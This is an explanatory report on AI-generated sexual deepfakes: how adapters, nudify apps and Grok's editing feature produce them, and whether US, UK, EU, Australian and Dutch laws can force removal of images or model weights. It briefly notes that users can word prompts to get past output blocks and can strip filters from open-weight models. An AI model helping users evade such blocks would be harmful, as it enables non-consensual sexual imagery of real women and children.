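*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined openly shared models on one large hosting site and found 34,439 that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. About 80% of these were adapters of the kind described above. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of the models in December 2024 alone. Users downloaded the models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

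Of 2,083 person-specific models examined from two hosting sites, 96% depicted women. So did 97 of the 100 most downloaded "celebrity" models, which mostly depicted actresses and musicians. Uploaders applied the "celebrity" tag loosely, and at least one model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A few users uploaded many of the models, including one who uploaded 975.

The study does not show how many sexual images people made. The researchers generated none, for ethical reasons, and one download can lead to no images or thousands. Only 0.2% of the models had the tag "nude", but 14.5% had the tag "sexy". The site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The count also leaves out adapters that people train at home and never share, which probably include models of former partners and classmates.

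### Why a supplied photo needs nothing in the weights

In ordinary generation, the network's noise prediction is ε_θ(xₜ, t, c), where θ is the weights and c is the prompt. A model that edits pictures can also take the uploaded photo y as an input, so the prediction becomes ε_θ(xₜ, t, c, y). The victim's face enters through y, and the weights are the same whoever is in the photo. In training, the model learned to keep the person in y recognizable while changing what the prompt specifies, and it can do this with a face that was not in its training data.

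Sometimes the software replaces only the clothed part of a photo and leaves the rest unchanged, so the model doesn't draw the face. Cui and colleagues found 2,363 images of this kind in their forum collection. A single photo can also be the starting frame of a short video.

This route is cheap and easy for an abuser to use. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image. In a 2026 report cited by Ding and colleagues, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos or put them in minimal clothing.

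The portrait the patient uploaded could affect the nudify site's weights only if the operator kept it and later trained a model on it.

### The Grok episode

The largest known burst of such images came from a mainstream product. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced a feature that let X users edit pictures posted there with one click, using Grok. Use of Grok's image generator surged on December 29. A stranger no longer had to save a woman's photo and find a disreputable website to alter it, because the photo could be edited on X.

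The most useful count is in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. With the help of software, it classified 12,995, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualized images of people. This implies a total of about 3 million such images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. From 101 images in the sample, the group also estimated that 23,000 images appeared to depict children. Sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

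The 3 million figure counts "sexualized" images, which included images of people in swimwear or underwear. People often misreport it as a count of victims or undressed photos. The researchers did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, so they could not separate edited photos from images made with text alone, or tell who had consented. The timing suggests the editing feature drove the surge, but the share of edited photos is unknown.

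X limited the feature to paying users and added restrictions on undressing people in photos five days later, on January 14. In June 2026, *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Lawsuits followed, and Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports two by Democratic attorneys general.

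### Which route abusers use against private people

Nobody appears to have counted how many abusive images were made by each method. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the requests in Cui and colleagues' study. Of 16,876 requests for sexual images, 12,615 (75%) targeted people who were not celebrities. Requests typically included a photo of the target, usually an ordinary clothed one. One producer's rules for requesters began by asking for a single picture, which is enough for an editing model but far fewer than the 20 or so that an adapter normally needs.

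Cui and colleagues found 864 sexual adapters of specific people shared on the board, and 98.6% of them depicted female celebrities. SDXL, the most common base model for shared adapters, accounted for 36% of the fully generated images of celebrities but only 18% of those of other people. Non-celebrities appeared in 60% of the videos, which people typically make from one photo.

The models probably had not learned what most of these private targets look like, since older models needed hundreds of captioned pictures to learn a likeness. That leaves a supplied photo as the main route, though its exact share is unknown. A request board attracts people who cannot make the images themselves, so it would miss a man who trains an adapter on photos of his ex-girlfriend himself. But it would also miss the customers of nudify sites, who supply a photo and may far outnumber the people who train adapters.

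### What deleting a person's data would have prevented

If a developer had removed everything about the victim from a general model before anyone used it, the removal would have affected each kind of image as follows.

| Situation | Where the face comes from | Would deletion from the general model have prevented the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized picture | General model's weights | Yes, if the developer also removed near-copies |
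| Learned likeness | General model's weights | Probably, if it removed enough of the person's pictures |
| Person-specific adapter | Extra weights trained by someone else | No |
| Supplied photo | The user's upload | No |

To remove a learned likeness from a model, a developer might have to remove nearly all of the person's pictures from the training set. If a politician had 2,000 pictures in the training set of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the developer would have to remove more than 1,750 to get below the threshold of 234. Removing one leaked nude would make almost no difference, because the model learned the face from ordinary portraits. The developer would also have to search for every spelling of the name, as Newton's case shows. Even then, an abuser could recreate the likeness by using a few of the politician's portraits from the web with an adapter or an editing model.

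Quist is in a worse position. Deleting her data could stop a model from reproducing the 2019 photograph, which would be worthwhile. But it would not have hindered the man from her cycling club or the patient at her clinic, because both supplied their own pictures of her.

In those two cases, the general model contributes only the naked body, which comes from pictures of other people, so Quist has no data in that model to delete. A developer could leave sexual pictures out of the training set, but if the weights are open, other people can train the model on them later. The developers of the video model used to make two-thirds of the videos in Cui and colleagues' collection reported filtering out all inappropriate content before training.

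## What removal orders for intimate images cover

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, if someone reposts the 2019 photograph of Dervla Quist on an American social network, the network has 48 hours from her request to remove it. The Act probably does not require anyone to change a model that can reproduce the photograph. But part of its wording comes from an older criminal law, and a lawyer could use that wording to argue that some weights files count as pictures.

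### Which pictures the US Act covers

The Act makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. Both parts use the term "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 law that lets victims sue, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. The image must show a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or else sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. A picture of a woman in a bikini does not normally qualify, so the Act would not have required X to remove all of the sexualized images that Grok produced.

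The person must also be identifiable. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a face, likeness or distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, to be "displayed in connection with" the picture. The 2022 law, which allows victims to sue, also counts information shown alongside the picture, such as a name in a caption. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't list such information, so a headless nude captioned with the person's name is a harder case for a removal request than for a lawsuit.

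There is also some doubt about whether the removal provisions cover computer-made pictures. The provisions require platforms to take down intimate visual depictions and do not separately mention digital forgeries, the Act's term for realistic fakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* says it is unsettled whether the 2022 law covers digitally modified images at all. A platform could use that doubt to resist a request to remove a fake, but the argument is weak because Congress defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal provisions, treats real and fake pictures alike.

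### Who has to remove them, and how

A covered platform is a website, app or online service that serves the public and meets one of two conditions. Either it primarily provides a forum for content from its users, or it publishes, curates, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Sites that mainly show material they selected themselves are also exempt, unless they meet the second condition.

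The privacy lawyers Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan think the test applies to each service rather than to the whole company. A software company could therefore be covered because of a small photo-sharing forum it runs. They are also unsure how broadly the FTC will read "service", which matters for a company that runs both a social network and an image generator.

A valid request is in writing and has four parts:

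- a signature, which can be electronic
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the picture is nonconsensual
- contact details

Quist does not need an account on the platform, and nothing in the Act limits requests to people in the United States. The platform must remove the picture within 48 hours of receiving her request and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies".

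The Act requires platforms to make only "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the meaning of that phrase among the Act's uncertainties. Under FTC guidance for businesses, victims need not report each duplicate. The guidance suggests, but does not require, that platforms keep hashes of removed pictures to stop them from reappearing and share the hashes of adults' pictures with StopNCII.org. A cropped or recolored version of Quist's photograph might not be "identical", in which case she would have to send another request.

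The Act also protects a platform from liability for removing material in good faith when the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. It contains no procedure for the uploader to object. A platform therefore faces more legal risk from leaving a picture up than from taking it down.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal provisions on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints. The week before, it had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. Platforms risk civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Congress also let the agency enforce the provisions against nonprofit organizations, over which it usually has no power. The Act does not give Quist a right to sue a platform that ignores her.

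On May 20 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The letters, which imposed no penalties, appear to be its only public action under the removal provisions against companies that generate images. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline.

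Prosecutors have gone further under criminal law. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized web domains used to publish fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a court had sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes that involved real and AI-generated explicit images and threats of violence. The Take It Down Act's maximum for publishing one picture is two years if the victim is an adult and three if a minor, so his sentence must rest on several counts or on other crimes too.

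The criminal part also contains the Act's clearest means of removing a weights file from an offender. A court must order a person convicted of publishing such images to forfeit personal property used to commit the crime. If a man trained an adapter on pictures of a woman, posted the results and was convicted, he would lose the computer that held the adapter. But the court could not order this unless he had published images, and anyone he had already sent the adapter to would still have it.

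### The Act applied to weights and generators

No court appears to have decided whether the removal provisions apply to weights, so the table gives a reading of the Act's text for four things Quist might want removed.

| Element | Posted image | Weights file | Hosted image generator | Model-sharing site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate visual depiction | Yes, if it shows nudity or sex | Arguable if it has memorized one | Its pictures, yes | Preview pictures, yes; model files, arguable |
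| Digital forgery | Yes, if it is a fake that looks real | No picture to judge until someone runs the model | Realistic fakes, yes | Realistic previews, yes |
| Covered platform | The site that shows it | Depends on who hosts the file | Unclear without a public gallery | Probably |
| Valid request | A link is enough | A link, and probably the prompt that triggers the picture | Hard if only the user saw the result | A link to the preview or file |
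| Removal in 48 hours | Delete the post | Withdraw the whole file | Delete the stored picture | Delete the preview, and perhaps the file |
| Known identical copies | Fingerprints can find them | The picture's fingerprint will not match the file | Only among stored pictures | Only among previews and identical files |
| Good-faith protection | Yes | Possibly, for a host that removes it | Yes, for stored pictures | Yes for previews, possibly for files |
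| FTC penalties | Yes | Only against a covered host | Only if it is a covered platform | Yes, if it is a covered platform |

A removal request has to concern a picture "published on the covered platform", and the Act does not define publishing. This wording fits generators badly because a generator typically shows its picture only to the person who requested it. A picture that a chatbot posts on a social network is published in the ordinary way, but it is much less clear that an app publishes a picture by showing it on one man's phone. Quist would probably not know that such a picture existed.

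In its template for warning letters to nudify sites, the FTC (2026) told each company that staff had "reason to believe" it was a covered platform, but did not specify which of the two conditions it met. The FTC said explicitly that the letters were not a formal finding. It complained that the sites had no process for requesting the removal of images "appearing on the platform". A site could apparently satisfy this complaint by adding a request form and deleting the images it stores, while its model continued to generate nude images from newly uploaded photographs. Other laws ban the tools themselves.

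Even if the company fully complied with Quist's removal request, its generator could produce another fake nude of her. The request would not cover the new image because it is not an identical copy of the one removed.

A site that shares models is more likely to be a covered platform, because its users supply most of its content. The Act's examples of user-generated content include games, which are software, so the content does not have to be a picture. But the site only has to remove intimate visual depictions. If someone uploads an adapter of Quist with three nude sample images, she can have the samples removed, but she can have the adapter removed only if it also counts as an intimate visual depiction of her.

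### Could a memorized picture count as a copy?

The best argument that removal orders could cover content memorized in model weights starts with the 2022 law's definition of an intimate visual depiction. The law defines it as a type of "visual depiction", a term whose meaning it takes from section 2256(5) of title 18, part of the federal law on child sexual abuse images. That section includes electronically stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image".

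A weights file is electronically stored data. If the model has memorized Quist's photograph, someone can convert the data into the photograph by running the model with the right prompt. The file is therefore an intimate visual depiction of her, and a site that offers it for download has published it. Her request would then fall under the main duty to remove the picture, so she would not need to rely on the words about identical copies.

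This argument is better than it first appears, because a JPEG file is also only a series of numbers, and nobody can see a person in it until software decodes it. Cooper and Grimmelmann's view that memorized data is in the model itself also supports the argument. The definition doesn't require the conversion to be simple or the data to hold only one picture.

The reply is that decoding a JPEG gives the same picture every time, whereas the same weights can produce an enormous number of different pictures, depending on the prompt and the noise. If the ability to produce a picture were enough to meet the definition, a general model would be an intimate visual depiction of nearly everyone it can draw. Quist's lawyer could answer that the rule should cover only memorized pictures. That would exclude learned likenesses, but the definition contains no such limit, so a judge would have to add it.

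Other parts of the Act suggest that Congress had visible pictures in mind. The person has to "appear" in the picture, and her face or another feature has to be "displayed". A host would have 48 hours to check a claim about a weights file, and the obvious way to check is to run the prompt and generate the nude image again. If the claim were right, the host could remove the picture only by withdrawing the whole model, because it could not retrain someone else's model in that time.

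The duty to remove identical copies helps Quist less. "Identical" probably doesn't require every pixel to match, or anyone could avoid the duty by saving the photograph again. But most of the copies in Majhi and Bagchi's audit differed from the originals in their details, and a picture with a changed face would be hard to call identical.

For a large general model, the reply is probably stronger than the argument. The argument works best for an adapter that someone trained on a few real nudes of one woman until it reproduced them. That file depicts one person, and a site can delete it without affecting anyone else. The man from Quist's cycling club trained his adapter on ordinary Instagram photographs, so it had no nude of her to memorize, and even this argument does not cover it.

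A site does not have to settle the question before removing an adapter. The good-faith protection covers "material claimed to be" a nonconsensual intimate depiction, and a site could plausibly rely on that broad wording. It would still need facts that made unlawful publication apparent, and explicit sample images on the same page would help show this.

### What a victim can win in a US lawsuit

Under the 2022 law, a victim can sue anyone who disclosed an intimate picture of her while knowing that she had not consented, or recklessly disregarding whether she had. She can recover either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. The law took effect on October 1, 2022, so Quist probably could not use it against her former partner for the 2019 post, though she could for a post made after that date.

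A court can also order the defendant to "cease display or disclosure of the visual depiction". That order stops the sharing but lets the defendant keep the file. The list of orders is not exhaustive, so a judge may be able to order deletion too, but deleting the images during a case can destroy the plaintiff's evidence. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, the defendant agreed not to delete any intimate images of the plaintiff and to give copies to her lawyer.

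This law defines "disclose" to include "make accessible". That helps someone suing over open weights, because a developer that offers a model for download arguably makes accessible whatever the model has memorized. The victim would still have to prove what the developer knew, and a developer that used software to download billions of pictures can say it did not know about Quist's photograph, at least until she wrote to complain.

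The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the US Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would add deletion. A court could order a defendant to "delete, destroy, or cease to display or disclose" a real intimate picture or a realistic fake. The bill would also make people liable in situations that the 2022 law does not clearly cover:

- Someone who makes a fake and keeps it private could be liable if he knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the person had not consented and was likely to suffer harm.
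- Someone who asks for a fake and receives it could be liable, which would cover the people who post requests on forums like the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied.
- A label stating that the picture is fake would be no defense.

The fixed damages would rise to $250,000 in cases linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever was later.

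The new verbs change less for weights than they seem to, because the object of "delete" is still the picture or the fake, and the bill keeps the borrowed definition of a visual depiction. A judge could clearly order the man from the cycling club to delete every fake nude he made, but ordering him to delete the adapter would require either the "capable of conversion" argument or a broad use of the court's general powers. The company behind the general model is an unlikely defendant because the bill covers people who "knowingly produced" a fake, and the company does not know what he typed.

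The bill may not become law. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described it in November as stalled in the House of Representatives. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks the positions of members of Congress, records no House vote. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

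### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with one another. These services must have systems designed to "swiftly take down" illegal content once they learn of it. In February 2026 the government announced plans for a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images. The Act defines content to include "data of any description", so a weights file on a model-sharing site is content. It is less clear that the file is illegal content, because it would also have to amount to an offense.

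The relevant offense, under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, is sharing an intimate photograph or film without consent. The Act's definition of a photograph includes stored data that is "capable of conversion into a photograph", so the American argument can be made in Britain in almost the same words. The reply to it also applies, because the photograph must be one that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state. A British claimant has one advantage because the duty does not depend on finding an identical copy. But the regulator, Ofcom, enforces the duty mainly by judging whether a service's systems are adequate, and does not rule on each picture.

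British deletion powers mostly concern offenders. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it. On conviction, a court can take away the image and anything containing it, which plainly includes a laptop with the picture on it. Experts disagree on whether weights that can reproduce a picture "contain" it, but the court could take the laptop without deciding that question.

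The EU rule is more clearly limited to material the public can access. Article 23 of Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires countries to ensure that "publicly accessible" online material that is the subject of certain crimes is promptly removed or blocked, including by binding orders. For a fake, the crime is producing or altering it and "subsequently making" it "accessible to the public", so the rule doesn't cover a fake that its maker keeps private. The countries bound by the directive have until June 14, 2027, to put it into national law.

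Open weights on a public website are publicly accessible, but the directive covers "images, videos or similar material". It has no words like "capable of conversion" that would extend this phrase to stored data, so someone would have to persuade a court that a file of numbers is similar to an image or video. With closed weights, the argument fails earlier because the public cannot access the file.

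## Laws and orders aimed at the generating tool

Some newer laws regulate what a tool can produce, so nobody has to prove what its weights contain. A regulator can run the tool and look at the result. This approach fits the case of Dervla Quist, whose staff portrait a patient uploaded to a nudify site, because the site's model may have learned nothing about her. But a company can usually comply by blocking the output without changing the weights.

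### Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota was the first US state to ban nudification technology itself. Its law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, took effect on August 1, 2026. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a "website, application, software, program, or other service" from letting a user access, download or use the service to nudify a picture or video, and from nudifying one for the user. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service.

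To count as nudified, a picture must have been altered or generated to show an intimate part that "an original unaltered image" of an identifiable person did not show. It must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to that identifiable person.

The law does not punish the user. Legislators heard from three women whose pictures the same man had nudified. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he was a friend of more than 20 years who took a family photo from her private Facebook account, and that he had done the same to over 80 other women. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that laws against individual users are not enough, partly because more than half of victims don't know who made the pictures.

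The person depicted can sue the company for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees, and can ask for an injunction. Either she or the company must reside in Minnesota, so Quist, who lives in Cork, could sue only a company based there. The state attorney general can also seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a thousand unlawful uses could in theory cost a company $500 million.

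The ban exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment to control the output. This exemption protects ordinary photo editors such as Photoshop.

Minnesota's law plainly covers a finished nudify service, but it never mentions models, weights or adapters. A lawyer could argue that a weights file is "software" that a user can download. The developer would probably answer that a user needs technical skill to nudify a picture with it. That argument would be stronger for a bare general model than for a ready-made adapter, which a user may only have to load before typing a short prompt. A site that hosts other people's adapters might also rely on section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for content their users provide. Minnesota's law expressly preserves that protection.

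The definition also fits memorized pictures badly. Quist's 2019 photograph already shows her naked, so a model that reproduced it would not add an intimate part that the original did not show.

### xAI's lawsuit and the October order

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued Minnesota's attorney general on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Two days later it asked for an emergency order to stop enforcement. Judge Donovan Frank's *Order* (2026) refused on July 31 because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law.

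On September 4 Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge treated the delay as evidence that xAI did not really fear irreparable harm. Frank also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state. Frank did not decide whether the law is constitutional, calling the issues complex and leaving them for later in the case, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

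xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to pause the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

The Eighth Circuit disagreed and on October 2 granted xAI an injunction that blocks enforcement while the appeal proceeds, according to a Reuters story in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it gives no indication of what the judges think of the free-speech argument.

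It is less clear whom the order protects. News reports described the whole law as on hold, but in July xAI asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI, and the attorney general is the only defendant. If the appeals court granted no more than that, Minnesota could still enforce the law against other companies, and victims could still sue.

### Is the law too broad?

The main criticism of Minnesota's law is that it does not mention consent. Masnick (2026), in Techdirt's *nudification* posts, gives an example from the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson. If Tewson uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, Grok would break the law by complying, because the law's list of intimate parts, borrowed from the state's criminal sexual conduct code, includes the inner thigh.

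xAI objects to other omissions too. A company can be liable even if it did not know about the picture, banned such pictures and tried to stop them, and even if the user never shared the result. There is no exception for art, medicine, journalism or politics. xAI contrasts this with Minnesota's earlier law against sharing real intimate pictures, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020, in *State v. Casillas*, because it contained many of those limits.

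The First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff thinks xAI has strong arguments, especially on consent. But he also said in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that Minnesota's law should be easier to defend than a California law on election deepfakes that a court had largely blocked, because the California law restricted political speech.

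The state mainly replies that the law regulates a tool, not speech. It compares nudification software to lock picks, whose sale expresses nothing even if the buyer uses them to break into a bookstore. If courts accept this, the state has to meet a less demanding constitutional test. The state also argues that xAI cannot defend the rights of users who want to nudify people, because xAI bans those users and has sued some of them.

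The state says parody is safe because the law covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe are real. It says consenting adults can take a real nude photo instead. It also argues that the harm occurs when the tool makes the picture, even if nobody shares it, so rules about sharing come too late. As proof that existing laws have not worked, the state cites a figure from xAI's own complaint of more than 70,000 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse images in 2026.

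The reply about consenting adults is weak. It doesn't explain why Tewson should have to put on a bikini and find a camera, and it accepts a ban on harmless pictures of oneself to stop harmful pictures of others. But a legislature could fix this in the drafting by adding a consent exception while still regulating the tool, and it could protect companies that take reasonable precautions. Not every civil liberties group opposed the bill; the ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) records the group's support in February.

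xAI did not propose to retrain its model in order to comply. It told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, and the state's brief quotes its admission that it can switch off the image-editing feature selectively. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* points out that people in different states could therefore get different versions of one nationwide service. The company can do this with a single set of weights, by checking where a user is before it runs the model.

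### The European Union's ban

The EU's ban has two limits that critics say Minnesota's law lacks. It applies only without the depicted person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", and it lets a general-purpose product stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards. The ban is a new part of Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It began to apply on December 2, 2026, with no exemption for systems already on the market.

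The ban covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activities, as well as child sexual abuse material. For a provider, meaning a company that develops a system and puts it on the market, Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* distinguishes two cases. One is a system intended to make such images, such as a nudify app. The other is a system with a different purpose that meets all of these conditions:

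- The provider could reasonably foresee that the system would make such images, given how it was built and trained and what it lets users do, and users can get the same result again.
- A user can get them without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that the provider has seen or that others have reported.

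Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Both can work without changing the weights. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can therefore comply by using filters, as long as they work reliably.

Open-weight models are a harder case. If a user can turn off a filter by editing a line of code, that edit is difficult to call a significant technical modification, and the filter does not reliably prevent anything. The developer might then have to change what the model itself can generate, for example by leaving nudity out of the training set. This is the only point where the ban could push a company to change its weights. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 5.

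However, the ban applies to an "AI system", and the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system. A bare weights file, with no interface for using it, is probably outside the ban, although a company that builds the model into an app is covered. Likewise, a site that only offers an adapter for download may fall outside the ban, while a site that lets visitors run it in their browsers is offering a system. It is also unclear whether loading someone else's adapter counts as a "significant technical modification". Loading one can take only a few clicks, but it changes the model's effective weights.

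The ban is narrower for deployers, the organizations and people who use a system. They break it only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so it probably doesn't cover the man from Quist's cycling club, who trained an adapter on her Instagram photographs at home. If he gives the adapter away as a hobby, he is probably not a provider either, because putting a product on the market under the Act means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Other laws against making or sharing intimate images would have to deal with him.

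The ban helps Quist more with the memorized 2019 photograph. Unlike Minnesota's law, it does not require the tool to add nudity to an original picture, and she never consented to the model generating the photograph. A provider could say that it did not foresee that one caption among billions would produce her photograph. That excuse fails once she reports the prompt and others can repeat the result, because the provider's safeguards must correct reported misuse. But the easiest correction is to block the prompt, which would leave the pattern that produces the photograph in the weights.

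Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The EU's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, which would include Grok. National authorities supervise most others. Quist can complain to an authority, but the ban doesn't give her a claim for damages.

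Regulators have not yet settled how they will interpret these conditions. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Britain and Australia

Britain relies on criminal law to control generating tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, proposed an offense of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse), with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs and electronic information made or adapted for creating such images.

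Electronic information includes weights, so the offense covers an adapter trained to produce abuse images of children, even if nobody has used it yet. Because possession is enough, the offense also covers a copy on a private computer, unlike Minnesota's law and the EU ban. It does not cover an ordinary general-purpose model, since the developer did not make it for that purpose, but it would cover a version that someone trained further on abuse images.

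This offense does not help Quist, who is an adult. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban creating and supplying nudification tools, and it planned to use the same bill. A ban on tools designed to undress people would fit the nudify site well but a general model badly. An adapter that merely depicts Quist would be a doubtful case, because its maker could say he designed it for ordinary portraits. The scope of both offenses depends on the wording of the final Act, and each applies only once its provisions come into force.

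Australia has gone further than the others in regulating the sites that share models. An industry standard under its Online Safety Act, which took effect in December 2024, sets separate duties for "model distribution platforms". Their terms of use must prohibit using models to make the most serious illegal material, and they must act when users break those terms. The regulator, eSafety, can seek penalties in court.

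The duties apply to the site whether the file is a general model or an adapter, and nobody has to show that the file contains a picture. A site can comply by changing its rules and withdrawing files, without altering any weights. But the standard concerns material such as child sexual exploitation and terrorist propaganda, and generally doesn't cover sexual images of adults, so a site could host the adapter of Quist without breaching it. In September 2025, the Australian government promised to restrict nudify tools as well.

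### The Dutch order against Grok

A court can also order one company to stop generating such images without waiting for a law about tools. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that helps victims of online abuse, brought a case over Grok, and in March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day that xAI failed to comply.

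An order like this requires a result but lets the company choose the method. xAI could refuse certain prompts, check finished images for nudity before showing them, or switch off photo editing for Dutch users. It could also retrain the model, but that would be slower and more expensive, and a daily penalty gives a company a strong reason to choose whatever works soonest.

The method matters less to someone whose photo a stranger uploads to Grok, as long as the block works. But a block can fail whenever users find new wording that gets past it, and victims may not notice. Enforcing the order depends on someone continuing to test the service. The order also binds only the parties to the case. If Dutch users moved to another company's generator, Offlimits would have to go back to court.

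## Whether regulators treat weights as personal data

A company can comply with a ban on tools that generate intimate images without changing its model's weights, as long as the model stops producing the images. Data protection law could reach the weights themselves, because it gives people rights over information about them wherever an organization keeps it. Those rights apply to weights only if the weights contain personal data.

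Since December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities have jointly held that whether weights are personal data depends on the model. Under their test, an adapter trained to depict Dervla Quist contains her personal data, and so does a general model from which someone could realistically obtain her 2019 photograph.

### The definition of personal data

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable individual. Quist's photograph relates to her because it shows her, and the caption names her. Without the caption, it would still be personal data if somebody could realistically work out who she is.

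Under the GDPR, whether model weights are personal data depends on whether the organization that holds them, or anyone else, has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person depicted. Cost, time and available technology all affect that likelihood. A method does not count if the chance of anyone using it is insignificant in practice, for example because it takes disproportionate effort or the law forbids it. If no method is reasonably likely to be used, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

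To identify a person from model weights, someone has to extract information and then connect it to that person. If the information is a picture of a face, anyone who knows the person can make the connection by looking, so the dispute is mostly about extraction.

### The two likelihoods

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out their joint position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board answered no, because training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights in mathematical form, and information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

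A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

1. Someone extracts personal data about a person in the training set directly from the model, for instance by working on the weights.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Each likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average rate of copying is not enough to meet the test. Stable Diffusion 1.4 rarely copied pictures in tests, but it reproduced Ann Graham Lotz's portrait when prompted with only her name. On that evidence the model fails the test, although no authority appears to have ruled on it.

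A model that fails because of Lotz does not necessarily contain data about everyone in its training set, so Quist would still have to show that it retains something about her.

The EDPB's test for anonymity covers more than memorized pictures. The EDPB includes inaccurate personal data that a model infers statistically, and it wants evidence that the model's outputs do not relate to people in the training data. Stable Diffusion generated a new picture of Barack Obama that researchers did not count as memorized. That picture would still count against the model under this test, because it shows someone in the training data. A model that has learned a person's likeness may therefore not be anonymous, even if no test detects copying.

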